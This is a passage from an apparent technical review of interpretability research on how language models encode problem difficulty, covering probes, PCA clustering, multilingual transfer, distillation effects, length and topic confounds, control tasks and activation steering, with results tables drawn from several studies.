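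When a probe's score rises with depth, researchers still need to check what the probe has learned. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, for example, traced a perfect score to the format of the problems. One check is to change the wording of the problems while keeping their difficulty fixed.

### The same problems in 21 languages

Translating a problem changes nearly all its words but not the mathematics. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the 3,975 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. At each layer, they trained a probe on the last prompt token's activations for about 3,000 problems in one language, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so in that language and in each of the other 20. No problem appeared in both the training and test sets, even in translation.

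| Model | Layers | Same language: Spearman | Peak layer | Other languages: Spearman | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.82 | 30.1 | 0.78 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.81 | 22.6 | 0.77 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.80 | 12.1 | 0.76 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.85 | 14.3 | 0.78 | 8.6 |

In every model, a probe works best on the language it was trained on at a later layer than the one where it transfers best to other languages. These peak layers are averages over languages or language pairs. Civelli and colleagues infer that the model first estimates difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on the language, then refines that estimate in a form specific to each language.

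Fixing the LLaMA-3.1-8B probes at the layer that is best for their own language lowers their correlation on other languages by 0.18, from 0.78 to about 0.61. Fixing them at the layer that is best for transfer lowers their correlation on their own language by only 0.014. The best layer for a single language is around layer 30, but a probe half as deep is nearly as accurate on that language and transfers much better to others.

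This result shows that a late layer can rank problems by difficulty very well along a direction that depends on how the problems are written. This could help explain the fading clusters. The plots of Yang and colleagues may pool different kinds of text, which could blur the clusters at such a layer even though difficulty remains readable within each kind.

The transfer scores are limited evidence that the models represent difficulty independently of language. Formulas and digits survive translation, and long problems usually stay long, so a probe could transfer by relying on these features. They are also easy to pick up in the early layers, where transfer works best. Late layers are hard to compare across models, because same-language performance peaks at 94% of the depth in LLaMA-3.1-8B but only 40% in Qwen3-8B. Transfer also falls more sharply in the later layers of Qwen3-8B. Lugoloobi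 and Russell class the Qwen3 models as reasoning-focused, so reasoning training could explain this, but so could any other difference between Qwen3 and Llama.

### Probe scores before and after reasoning training

The results for all 60 models include every one of the eight models in the clustering study, as well as the base models that Yang and colleagues left out. Each cell gives the best Spearman correlation for the base, instruction-tuned and distilled version, in that order:

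| Base model | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.824 / 0.832 / 0.833 | 0.541 / 0.575 / 0.629 | 0.454 / 0.464 / 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.838 / 0.842 / 0.842 | 0.564 / 0.635 / 0.658 | 0.399 / 0.506 / 0.473 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 / 0.864 / 0.871 | 0.624 / 0.757 / 0.718 | 0.489 / 0.549 / 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 / 0.849 / 0.851 | 0.630 / 0.616 / 0.705 | 0.530 / 0.504 / 0.531 |

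On AMC, the correlations for the distilled and instruction-tuned versions never differ by more than 0.007. With 500 problems, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so these differences are well within the noise. The base models' correlations are nearly as strong, which suggests that the AMC signal comes mostly from pretraining and that neither distillation nor instruction tuning changes it much.

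The results in the other two columns are less consistent across model families. Distilled models score higher on Codeforces in three of the four families and lower on GSM8K in three of the four, but only the 14B model's gain of 0.089 on Codeforces is clearly larger than the noise. A general loss of difficulty information should have lowered the scores in all three columns.

These scores come from each model's best layer, so they could miss a distilled model that represents difficulty well in its middle layers but loses that information by the last one. Lee and colleagues train their probes on the final layer. Their probes predict DeepMath difficulty slightly better from the distilled 7B model than from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gap widens when they control for prompt length, topic and uncertainty about the next token, leaving correlations of 0.43 for the distilled model and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

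Distillation seems to rearrange the difficulty signal. Four neighbouring heads in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond more strongly to easy problems, but the same heads in the distilled model respond more strongly to hard ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that training redistributes the model's perception of difficulty without eliminating it.

The curves in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also suggest that reasoning training does not blur a model's late layers in general. The paper compares instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one Llama and two Qwen models, and the reasoning versions separate solvable from unsolvable problems better across the layers. Solvability is a different property from difficulty, but general blurring of the late layers should have weakened this separation too.

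Comparing finished models leaves doubt about what else differed in their training. Lugoloobi and Russell avoided this problem by following a single model through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems, rewarding correct answers, and saved the model after every step to fit new probes at each layer. The model's accuracy on 500 other MATH problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43. The AMC probes held steady or improved at all layers, especially in the middle. The GSM8K probes, whose labels come from the results of other language models, lost up to half of their score in the early and middle layers. This was a single run of one small model, and distillation might have a different effect, but the AMC result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to reason removes information about difficulty from the deeper layers.

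### How clusters fade while probes improve

The simplest explanation is that other features grow faster than difficulty does. Suppose that a model represents difficulty along one direction and two unrelated features along two others. The table uses the formulas for equal groups of easy and hard problems from the comparison of plots and probes:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between easy and hard averages | 2 | 6 |
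| Standard deviation within each group, same direction | 1 | 2 |
| Total variance along the difficulty direction | 2 | 13 |
| Variance of the two unrelated features | 4 and 1.5 | 400 and 100 |
| Place of difficulty among the components | 2nd | 3rd |
| Silhouette on PC2 | 0.42 | 0 |
| AUROC along the difficulty direction | 0.92 | 0.98 |

By the late layer, the gap between easy and hard tasks has tripled and a probe makes a quarter as many mistakes, but anyone who scores PC2 would report that the clusters have vanished. This example would explain why the distilled models have longer difference vectors and better probes but lower silhouette scores.

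Difficulty may also be spread over many components. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* trained probes on the top 1, 5, 20 or 50 principal components of each layer, and on all the dimensions. The probes predicted the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, wrote for each of 497 olympiad problems. With all the dimensions, the probes on four reasoning models reached Spearman correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 on new problems. The paper concludes that the probes draw on 20 to 50 dimensions. It averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so the number might differ for last-token activations.

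This is compatible with Sheng and colleagues' single direction, because one direction in activation space can combine many principal components, with a small weight on each. For example, if a direction weights 25 independent components equally, and easy and hard problems lie three standard deviations apart along it, they are only 0.6 standard deviations apart on each component. A probe that combines all 25 would have an AUROC of 0.98, while any one of them, such as PC2, would have an AUROC of 0.66 and a silhouette of about 0.08. If reasoning training spread difficulty over more components, easy and hard problems would overlap more in the principal-component plots, but probe performance would barely change.

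### Late layers turn towards the output

Clusters also merge in late layers for properties unrelated to difficulty. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed six-panel comic strips to Qwen3-VL-8B and asked about one panel at a time. They took the activation at a colon in the prompt for 500 strips with six questions each, and plotted all 3,000 activations with PCA at every layer. In the first 15 of the 36 layers, the activations for the six questions overlapped. Between about layer 20 and layer 28, they formed separate clusters, arranged in order from panel 1 to panel 6. Separation, measured by silhouette score, peaked at layer 23, and the clusters merged again after layer 30.

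The model answered correctly, so it hadn't lost the information about which panel the question concerned. Gandikota and Bau also found a direction that made the model count the panels from the other end, but only when they added it between layers 20 and 28, where the clusters were visible. The model apparently uses the panel number in those layers to find its answer, and later activations reflect the answer instead. In their other layer tests, each panel carried a random letter and the model had to name the letter. If the plots come from the same set-up, the correct letter for the third panel varies between strips, so there is no reason for third-panel questions to stay clustered in the late layers.

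Difficulty could fade in the same way, since a distilled model's final activations mainly have to produce an opening word that hardly varies. But if the final layers discarded everything except the next word, Sheng and colleagues' probes would predict length much less accurately there. Instead, their predictions improve in the Qwen models and stay level in Llama. Convergence on the output can push difficulty out of the top components, as in the table above, while leaving it readable by a probe.

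More general evidence also favours the middle layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested text representations from each layer of several kinds of model on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. On almost every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training objective, which for most language models is predicting the next token. Difficulty wasn't one of the tasks, but a silhouette score measures clustering, so the pattern probably holds for difficulty too.

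Skean and colleagues also measured how evenly the variation is distributed at each layer. If $p_k$ is the share that belongs to component $k$, as in PCA but without centring, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when a single component holds everything and $\log 10$, or about 2.3, when ten components hold equal shares. In models that predict the next token, the entropy over the tokens of a prompt dips in the middle layers. Massive values on a few tokens would also produce this dip, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is summarising the text. Fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning changes the entropy in these layers, and Skean and colleagues think this change preserves context that the model needs for later steps. Lee and colleagues suspect the opposite, compression, in the distilled model, but entropy over tokens and separation between difficulty levels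 are quite different measurements.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that difficulty affects the similarity between models' activations more in late layers than in early ones. They compared the last-token activations of 14 models on 800 problems using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same problems. Average similarity was 0.90 for problems that at most 4 of the models solved and 0.83 for problems that at least 10 solved. This difference was absent in the early layers, appeared in the middle layers and was largest at layer 18 on a scale of 20, though they measured only five depths. On GSM8K, similarity was instead lower for hard problems (0.76) than for easy ones (0.89).

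These scores compare models with each other, so they don't show that any one model represents easy and hard problems differently. Untrained models also scored higher than trained ones, which is odd. But the similarity between models depends on difficulty in late layers and not in earlier ones, which would be hard to explain if late layers treated easy and hard problems alike.

### Whether distillation loses anything

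The main evidence for a real loss is the poor transfer of the distilled model's DeepMath probe to MATH, with a correlation of 0.25 against 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Lee and colleagues put down to compression. The average predictions show the same weakness:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.33 | 3.02 | 3.53 | 3.84 | 4.56 |
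| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.26 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.23 | 3.47 | 3.81 | 3.95 | 4.40 |

The prediction rises by 2.2 from the easiest level to the hardest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.6 in the distilled model. The average correlation within single subjects, such as algebra, is 0.49 in the first model and 0.22 in the second, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain the difference.

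The narrow range shows only that the direction learned from DeepMath hardly separates the MATH levels. Another direction might separate them easily, and the work of Sheng and colleagues suggests that one exists. They trained on MATH itself, with the same distilled 7B model, and predicted its reasoning length with a correlation above 0.8. The averages of the five levels lay almost on a line. Reasoning length isn't the same as difficulty level, but the model wrote more on average at each harder level. The distilled model's late layers therefore still respond to how demanding a MATH problem is. They may lack a direction that works for both datasets, much as the late layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B lack one that works equally well for all languages.

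Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct would be a fairer comparison than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it shares the distilled model's base. Retraining the probes on MATH levels would then show whether the transfer explains the distilled model's weaker results. If the results were still weaker after retraining, Lee and colleagues would probably be right about compression.

None of these probe studies used Knights and Knaves or Countdown, so none directly contradicts the clustering result. Distilled models may keep track of difficulty in competition mathematics, where they were trained heavily, but lose track of it in logic puzzles. Fitting a probe at every layer to the activations behind the original plots would test this. The comparison should use puzzles of similar length and focus on the last few layers, where the distilled models' silhouettes were lowest.

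## What the difficulty signal tracks: human ratings, the model's own success, or length and topic

A probe that predicts difficulty labels may be detecting difficulty itself or something that tends to accompany it, such as a long prompt, an advanced topic or the style of a particular contest. Human ratings and the model's own success also measure different things, because people and models fail on different problems. Activations predict human ratings very well and the model's own success less well, but much of the accuracy on human ratings can be achieved from the wording of the problem alone.

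### Human labels and other models' labels

The best probes that Lugoloobi and Russell trained reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on AMC, with its human labels, and 0.58 on GSM8K, with labels from other language models. They conclude that models represent what people find hard better than what models find hard. Larger models also gained more on AMC. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the distance from a perfect correlation to the number of parameters $N$:

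$$1 - \rho = C N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent is 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K, so making a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining gap on AMC and 4% to 5% on GSM8K. The fit is loose, especially on GSM8K, where size explains only 12% of the variation.

But the two datasets differ in their range of difficulty as well as their labels. AMC spans many levels of competition, while GSM8K stays at primary-school level. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the probe is just as accurate, and this could explain the whole gap. For example, if a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, its correlation with true difficulty is 0.89 when difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.57 when difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.35.

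The two signals also diverged during the reinforcement-learning run, where the AMC probes held up and the GSM8K probes weakened. To test whether probe scores tracked ability, Lugoloobi and Russell removed the linear trend over training from both the probe scores and the model's accuracy on MATH, then compared the residuals. Checkpoints with above-trend AMC probe scores tended to have above-trend accuracy (slope +6.66, p < 0.001), while those with above-trend GSM8K probe scores tended to have below-trend accuracy (slope −0.63, p = 0.022).

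I would not put much weight on these p-values.

Subtracting a straight line from each quantity fully removes its trend only if the trend is linear. Accuracy often rises quickly in training and then levels off. If the AMC score does the same, both will be below their lines at the start and end and above them in the middle, so their deviations will correlate even if neither affects the other. A GSM8K score that drops quickly and then levels off would produce a negative slope for the same reason. The p-values are also calculated as if the run's 67 steps were independent, but successive versions of the model are nearly identical, so there are far fewer independent observations.

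### Human difficulty and the model's own success

GSM8K's labels describe the failures of other models, so they can't show whether activations predict a model's own failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by giving the same AMC problems both kinds of label, the difficulty for students and the model's own success rate. They trained linear probes on 640 problems, used 160 more to choose the layer and token position, and tested once on another 2,975. For comparison, they trained two predictors that never see the activations. One uses only the number of words in the problem. The other uses TF-IDF, which counts each word and gives less weight to words that appear in many problems. The table gives Spearman correlations, with GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort:

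| Label and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, word count | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success, activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
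| Own success, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success, word count | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Human-rated difficulty is easier to predict than the model's own success in every column, and this time both are predicted on the same problems. As GPT-OSS reasons for longer, its accuracy on these problems rises from 60% to 84%, while the score for predicting its success falls.

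Part of that fall is a matter of arithmetic. When a model solves nearly everything, most problems have the same label, and ties limit the Spearman correlation. If the model always fails a share $q$ of the problems and always solves the rest, even a perfect predictor reaches only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

With GPT-OSS's accuracies, this limit is 0.85 at low effort, 0.72 at medium and 0.64 at high. The real labels have six possible values instead of two, so the true limits are higher, but the observed scores fall in roughly the same proportion. AUROC, which has no such limit, falls from 0.79 to 0.69 on the same problems for predicting whether the most common of five answers is right, so the signal does seem to weaken.

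However, the decline does not occur on every dataset. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the average AUROC over three mathematics datasets falls from 0.78 to 0.64, but about four fifths of that drop comes from AIME 2025. That dataset has 30 problems, and GPT-OSS failed two of them at high effort. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the AUROC stays at about 0.85.

Two further results support the distinction between human and model difficulty. As reasoning effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions of model difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe also predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human difficulty scores did at every effort level. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Reasoning length may therefore track human difficulty more closely than it tracks the model's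 risk of failure, which matters for studies that use length as a difficulty label.

Models and people also differ in how their performance changes with rated difficulty. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared six language models with human competitors on 360 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Human scores correlated strongly with rated difficulty (0.80), while the models' average accuracy was about the same at all three difficulty levels.

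These results don't establish that a probe reads something specific to the model, because another model's activations might predict the same failures equally well. Another model's activations did predict reasoning length equally well in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, which probed four models for how much Qwen3.5-4B would write. The correlation was 0.786 with Qwen's own activations and 0.788 with those of Olmo-3-7B-Think. These probes apparently track a property of the problem that appears in all four models. Repeating this comparison with success labels would be a good test of whether any of the success signal is specific to one model.

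A model's own success may also be harder to predict because the model need not represent it. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out, correctness depends on the world as well as the model, whereas refusing to answer is a decision the model has to compute. In the paper's experiments, activations predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than prompt features did, but they predicted refusals 7.4 points better than a TF-IDF baseline.

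Distillation could make a model's own failures harder to predict without affecting how well a probe predicts human difficulty labels. On AMC's human labels, the distilled 7B model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct have the same probe score. For predicting each model's own success on MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.74 for the distilled model and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A shortage of failures doesn't explain the distilled model's lower score, since GPT-OSS at high effort solves about as many MATH problems and its probe reaches 0.86.

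### What the words alone predict

TF-IDF uses only weighted word counts and can't attempt a solution, but it correlates at 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty on AMC. Squaring the correlations suggests that TF-IDF explains roughly 52% of the variance, compared with 76% for the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Word counts therefore explain about two thirds as much variance as the activations, so a difficulty probe should be compared with the TF-IDF score rather than with zero. On programming problems, TF-IDF was slightly better than the distilled 7B model's activations at predicting whether that model would solve a problem within five attempts, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.81.

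A probe could score well partly by recognising which contest a problem comes from. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, "irreducible fraction", "1000" and "least" were associated with long predicted reasoning, and "compute" and "what is" with short. The first two are typical of the AIME, where every answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, so problems often ask for a remainder after division by 1000 or for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Twelve surface features of the text explained about half the variance in the probe's predictions. On new problems, though, those features reached a correlation of only 0.52 and TF-IDF reached 0.60, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for activations, so the activations do add some information.

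A text classifier trained to predict difficulty on one benchmark may be less accurate on another. Helzerman and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model often used for classification, to predict difficulty levels from a problem and its written solution. It predicted the exact level for 42% to 57% of problems from the benchmark it was trained on, but for only 29% to 37% of problems from another.

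Giving a probe surface features alongside the activations does not reliably control for those features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gave a probe 24,576 activation values and a handful of surface features, and the probe put almost no weight on the surface features. Compressing the activations before fitting the probe solved the problem. Proof depth and prompt length alone then predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.686, against 0.758 for the activations. Once the baseline included features of the question, the activations added only about 0.05.

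### Prompt length and puzzle size

Word count is a poor guide to human difficulty on AMC, but in a Knights and Knaves puzzle it is almost the same thing as the difficulty label. Every extra person adds a name and a statement. Suppose the introduction takes 40 words and each person adds 15. A puzzle with $n$ people then has a length of

$$L = 40 + 15n$$

Now suppose that an activation tracks only length, along some direction $u$ of length 1, so that $h = Lu + \text{noise}$. Its position along $u$ is

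$$h \cdot u = 40 + 15n + \text{noise}$$

The puzzles are ordered by number of people, from two to eight, although the activations contain nothing about how hard the puzzles are to solve. A PCA plot, a silhouette score and a linear probe would all appear to show a difficulty signal. Countdown has the same problem to a lesser degree, because each extra number lengthens the prompt.

A longer problem may be harder because it contains more conditions to satisfy. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models generally fail more often on longer mathematics problems, and considers whether length contributes to the difficulty or is only a proxy for mathematical complexity. Activations that track length could therefore help predict failure without representing difficulty itself.

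### How much of the DeepMath signal is topic?

A different weakness of competition mathematics is that advanced topics tend to have high difficulty ratings. If differences between topics accounted for 70% of the variance in difficulty, a probe that detected only the topic would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.84, which is about what Lee and colleagues found on DeepMath.

They also computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities agree after removing what other variables predict about each. With a single control variable $z$, the partial correlation between probe score $x$ and difficulty $y$ is

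$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Lee and colleagues controlled for prompt length, topic and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token:

| Model | Probe and difficulty | After all three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.291 |

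They emphasise that all three correlations stay positive. The size of the drop seems more important, particularly for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where hardly anything remains.

Entropy can't account for most of the drop. Based on the other correlations Lee and colleagues report, controlling for entropy alone would leave about 0.79, 0.84 and 0.82. Prompt length is also an unlikely explanation, if it predicts difficulty as weakly on DeepMath as on AMC. Topic is therefore probably the cause of most of the drop.

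This doesn't make the whole signal spurious. Group theory is harder than prealgebra partly because it requires more background, so controlling for topic also removes some real difficulty. Within single MATH subjects, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranks problems better than the distilled model's probe, the reverse of their order in the table. Repeating the analysis with one control at a time, and with broad and narrow definitions of topic, would help explain this reversal.

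### Difficulty on planning tasks the probe has never seen

Testing a probe on an entirely new kind of task prevents it from relying on the average difficulty of familiar ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did this with 1,040 planning questions, 130 from each of eight tasks. One task asks which actions are possible now, for example, and another asks what can ever become true. They estimated difficulty from models' answers, using a form of item response theory in which a model must overcome two separate difficulties:

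$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1 - b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2 - b_2)}}$$

Here $b_1$ mainly concerns working out single steps and $b_2$ concerns exploring what is reachable, while $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's abilities at each. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on seven tasks to predict both difficulties, tested them on the eighth, and repeated this for every task. Lower errors are better:

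| Predictor | Error, Qwen3.5-9B | Error, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations without surface information | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Surface features | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Activations, shuffled labels | 3.99 | 4.24 |
| Task identity | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The surface features are plan length and three measures of the problem's size. In the 27B model, the probe beats the task-identity baseline by 1.28, but by only 0.40 after Huang and colleagues remove what those four features predict linearly. Most of the probe's advantage therefore overlaps with these simple features. In the 9B model, the same correction removes little of the advantage.

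The task-identity baseline is a weak comparison because it has no information about a task missing from its training data, so it can do little better than guess the average. Holding out whole tasks does prevent the probe from exploiting task identity. However, Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which favours the activations, and eight tasks are few for a test of generalisation. The results are still some evidence that the difficulty information in activations generalises across kinds of problem.

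Size is also a doubtful label for difficulty, because questions with longer plans were somewhat easier on the study's second difficulty measure (correlation −0.28).

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task for probes that identify parts of speech. The task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

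On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were nearly equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but higher selectivity on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe does better on the first layer because words are easier to identify there. A difficulty probe on an early layer could similarly benefit if words or length are easy to decode from that layer.

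For numerical labels, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels and measures how much lower the probe's error is on the real ones:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real labels}}{\text{error on shuffled labels}}$$

For the planning probes, this gives 0.18 for the 9B model and 0.36 for the 27B model.

As with silhouette scores, shuffling labels across all problems can't reveal whether a probe relies on length. The random labels have to be tied to a property that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. If prompt length replaced position, the first control would measure how well a probe can do using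 length alone, and the second would show whether it separates easy from hard problems of equal length.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe may succeed on a control task because the activations already contain what the task requires. This makes it harder to judge the probe's capacity, but it is less of a problem here because researchers want to know how easily length can be read from the activations.

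### Separating difficulty from length

The simplest remedy is to compare puzzles of the same length. A program can generate thousands of three-person Knights and Knaves puzzles with equal word counts, and a solver can record how many cases it has to check to solve each one. This count varies from puzzle to puzzle, so it can serve as a difficulty label. The model's success rate on each puzzle would provide a second label. A probe trained on these puzzles can't use length or the number of people to predict either label.

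A crossed design also measures how much length contributes. It needs easy problems with irrelevant padding and hard problems in compact wording, in addition to the usual short easy and long hard ones. Suppose these are the average positions along a probe's direction:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Hard problem | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Lengthening a problem moves its position along the direction by 1.5, and making it harder moves it by 1.0. In an ordinary dataset, which mostly contains short easy problems and long hard ones, the gap between easy and hard problems would be 2.5. All of that gap would look like an effect of difficulty, although 60% of it comes from length. A direction that tracked length alone would give easy and hard problems of the same length the same position.

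Padding must not change how hard the problem is. Huang and colleagues found that irrelevant filler barely changed accuracy on one planning task, while misleading information lowered it by 23 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B. Researchers should therefore remeasure the model's success rate on the padded problems.

Rewording hard problems in the vocabulary of easy ones tests how much a difficulty probe depends on wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a similar approach to test whether activations reveal what capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. One could rewrite AIME problems without their characteristic phrases and test probes trained on the originals. If the probes' scores fell as far as TF-IDF's, they were probably relying on the same words.

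Running the crossed design at every layer would also clarify the original clustering result. If the early clusters in distilled models reflect prompt length, they may blur only because later layers represent length less prominently.

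## Testing whether the model uses the difficulty direction

Moving a reasoning model's activations along a difficulty direction can make it reason for longer or stop sooner, so something in that direction affects later computation. However, the direction may control how long the model reasons without representing how hard the problem is. Moving activations towards "hard" slightly raised accuracy in distilled models but lowered it in a small mathematics model. One study found no difference between the effects of a difficulty direction and those of random directions.

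### Present but unused

Plots and probes analyse a copy of the activations outside the model. They can show that activations differ between easy and hard problems, but not that later layers use the difference. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the second of which is the problem's difficulty, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe would predict difficulty perfectly, yet changing the second number would not affect the answer. For this reason, Civelli and colleagues say their probes don't show that difficulty plays a causal role.

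To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a vector $r$:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

If $r$ points from easy problems to hard ones, a positive $\lambda$ moves the activation towards "hard" and a negative one towards "easy". The opposite test is ablation, which removes the difference. With $d$ for the direction scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ for the average activation, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the language of a text, uses

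$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Every problem then has the same position along $d$. If the model relies on that position, its behaviour should change.

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the same paper also steers along random directions, with pushes of the same size. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the difficulty direction, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.02. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* calculates a p-value from this comparison as in the shuffling test for silhouette scores, with random directions in place of shuffled labels. It uses 5 to 20 random directions. The lowest possible p-value with five is 0.17, and at least 20 are needed to get below 0.05.

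### Adding the difficulty vector to reasoning models

Sheng and colleagues averaged their four vectors, each the difference between a harder MATH level and level 1. They multiplied the result by a $\lambda$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and added it to the activations of reasoning models at every layer and every token. These additions accumulate across layers, so a $\lambda$ of 0.2 has a larger effect on the activations than its size suggests. If the vector were the same at all 28 layers of the distilled 7B model, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 would shift the last layer by 5.6 times the average gap between level 1 and the harder levels. The real shift is probably smaller, because activations generally grow with depth.

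On mathematics problems, subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while adding it lengthened the reasoning. The final answer that follows the reasoning stayed about the same length. Moderate positive steering gave these changes in accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 82.77 → 83.00 | 28.33 → 29.58 | 44.41 → 44.67 |
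| Distilled Qwen 7B | 92.17 → 92.65 | 50.42 → 55.00 | 58.13 → 58.80 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 93.67 → 94.05 | 61.25 → 67.08 | 62.19 → 63.02 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 94.05 → 94.67 | 63.75 → 67.50 | 63.46 → 64.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90 → 96.03 | 65.42 → 66.67 | 31.25 → 31.25 |

The gains are weak evidence that steering improves accuracy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each model tried them eight times, so the 7B model's rise from 50.42% to 55.00% is 11 more correct answers out of 240. The standard error of that difference could be as large as 4.6 points, about the size of the gain. Fourteen of the 15 scores rise and none falls, but if each reported score is the best of the four positive strengths, steering would beat the baseline four times out of five even if it had no effect.

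The changes in length are much larger and harder to dismiss. Sheng and colleagues also steered the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a test of predicting what a program will output:

| Model and task | Measure | $\lambda = -0.2$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, GPQA | reasoning tokens | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 |
| | accuracy | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
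| Distilled 14B, GPQA | reasoning tokens | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 |
| | accuracy | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | reasoning tokens | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 |
| | accuracy | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| Distilled 1.5B, program output | reasoning tokens | 1,972 | 4,682 | 10,482 |
| | accuracy | 26.3% | 8.7% | 0.8% |

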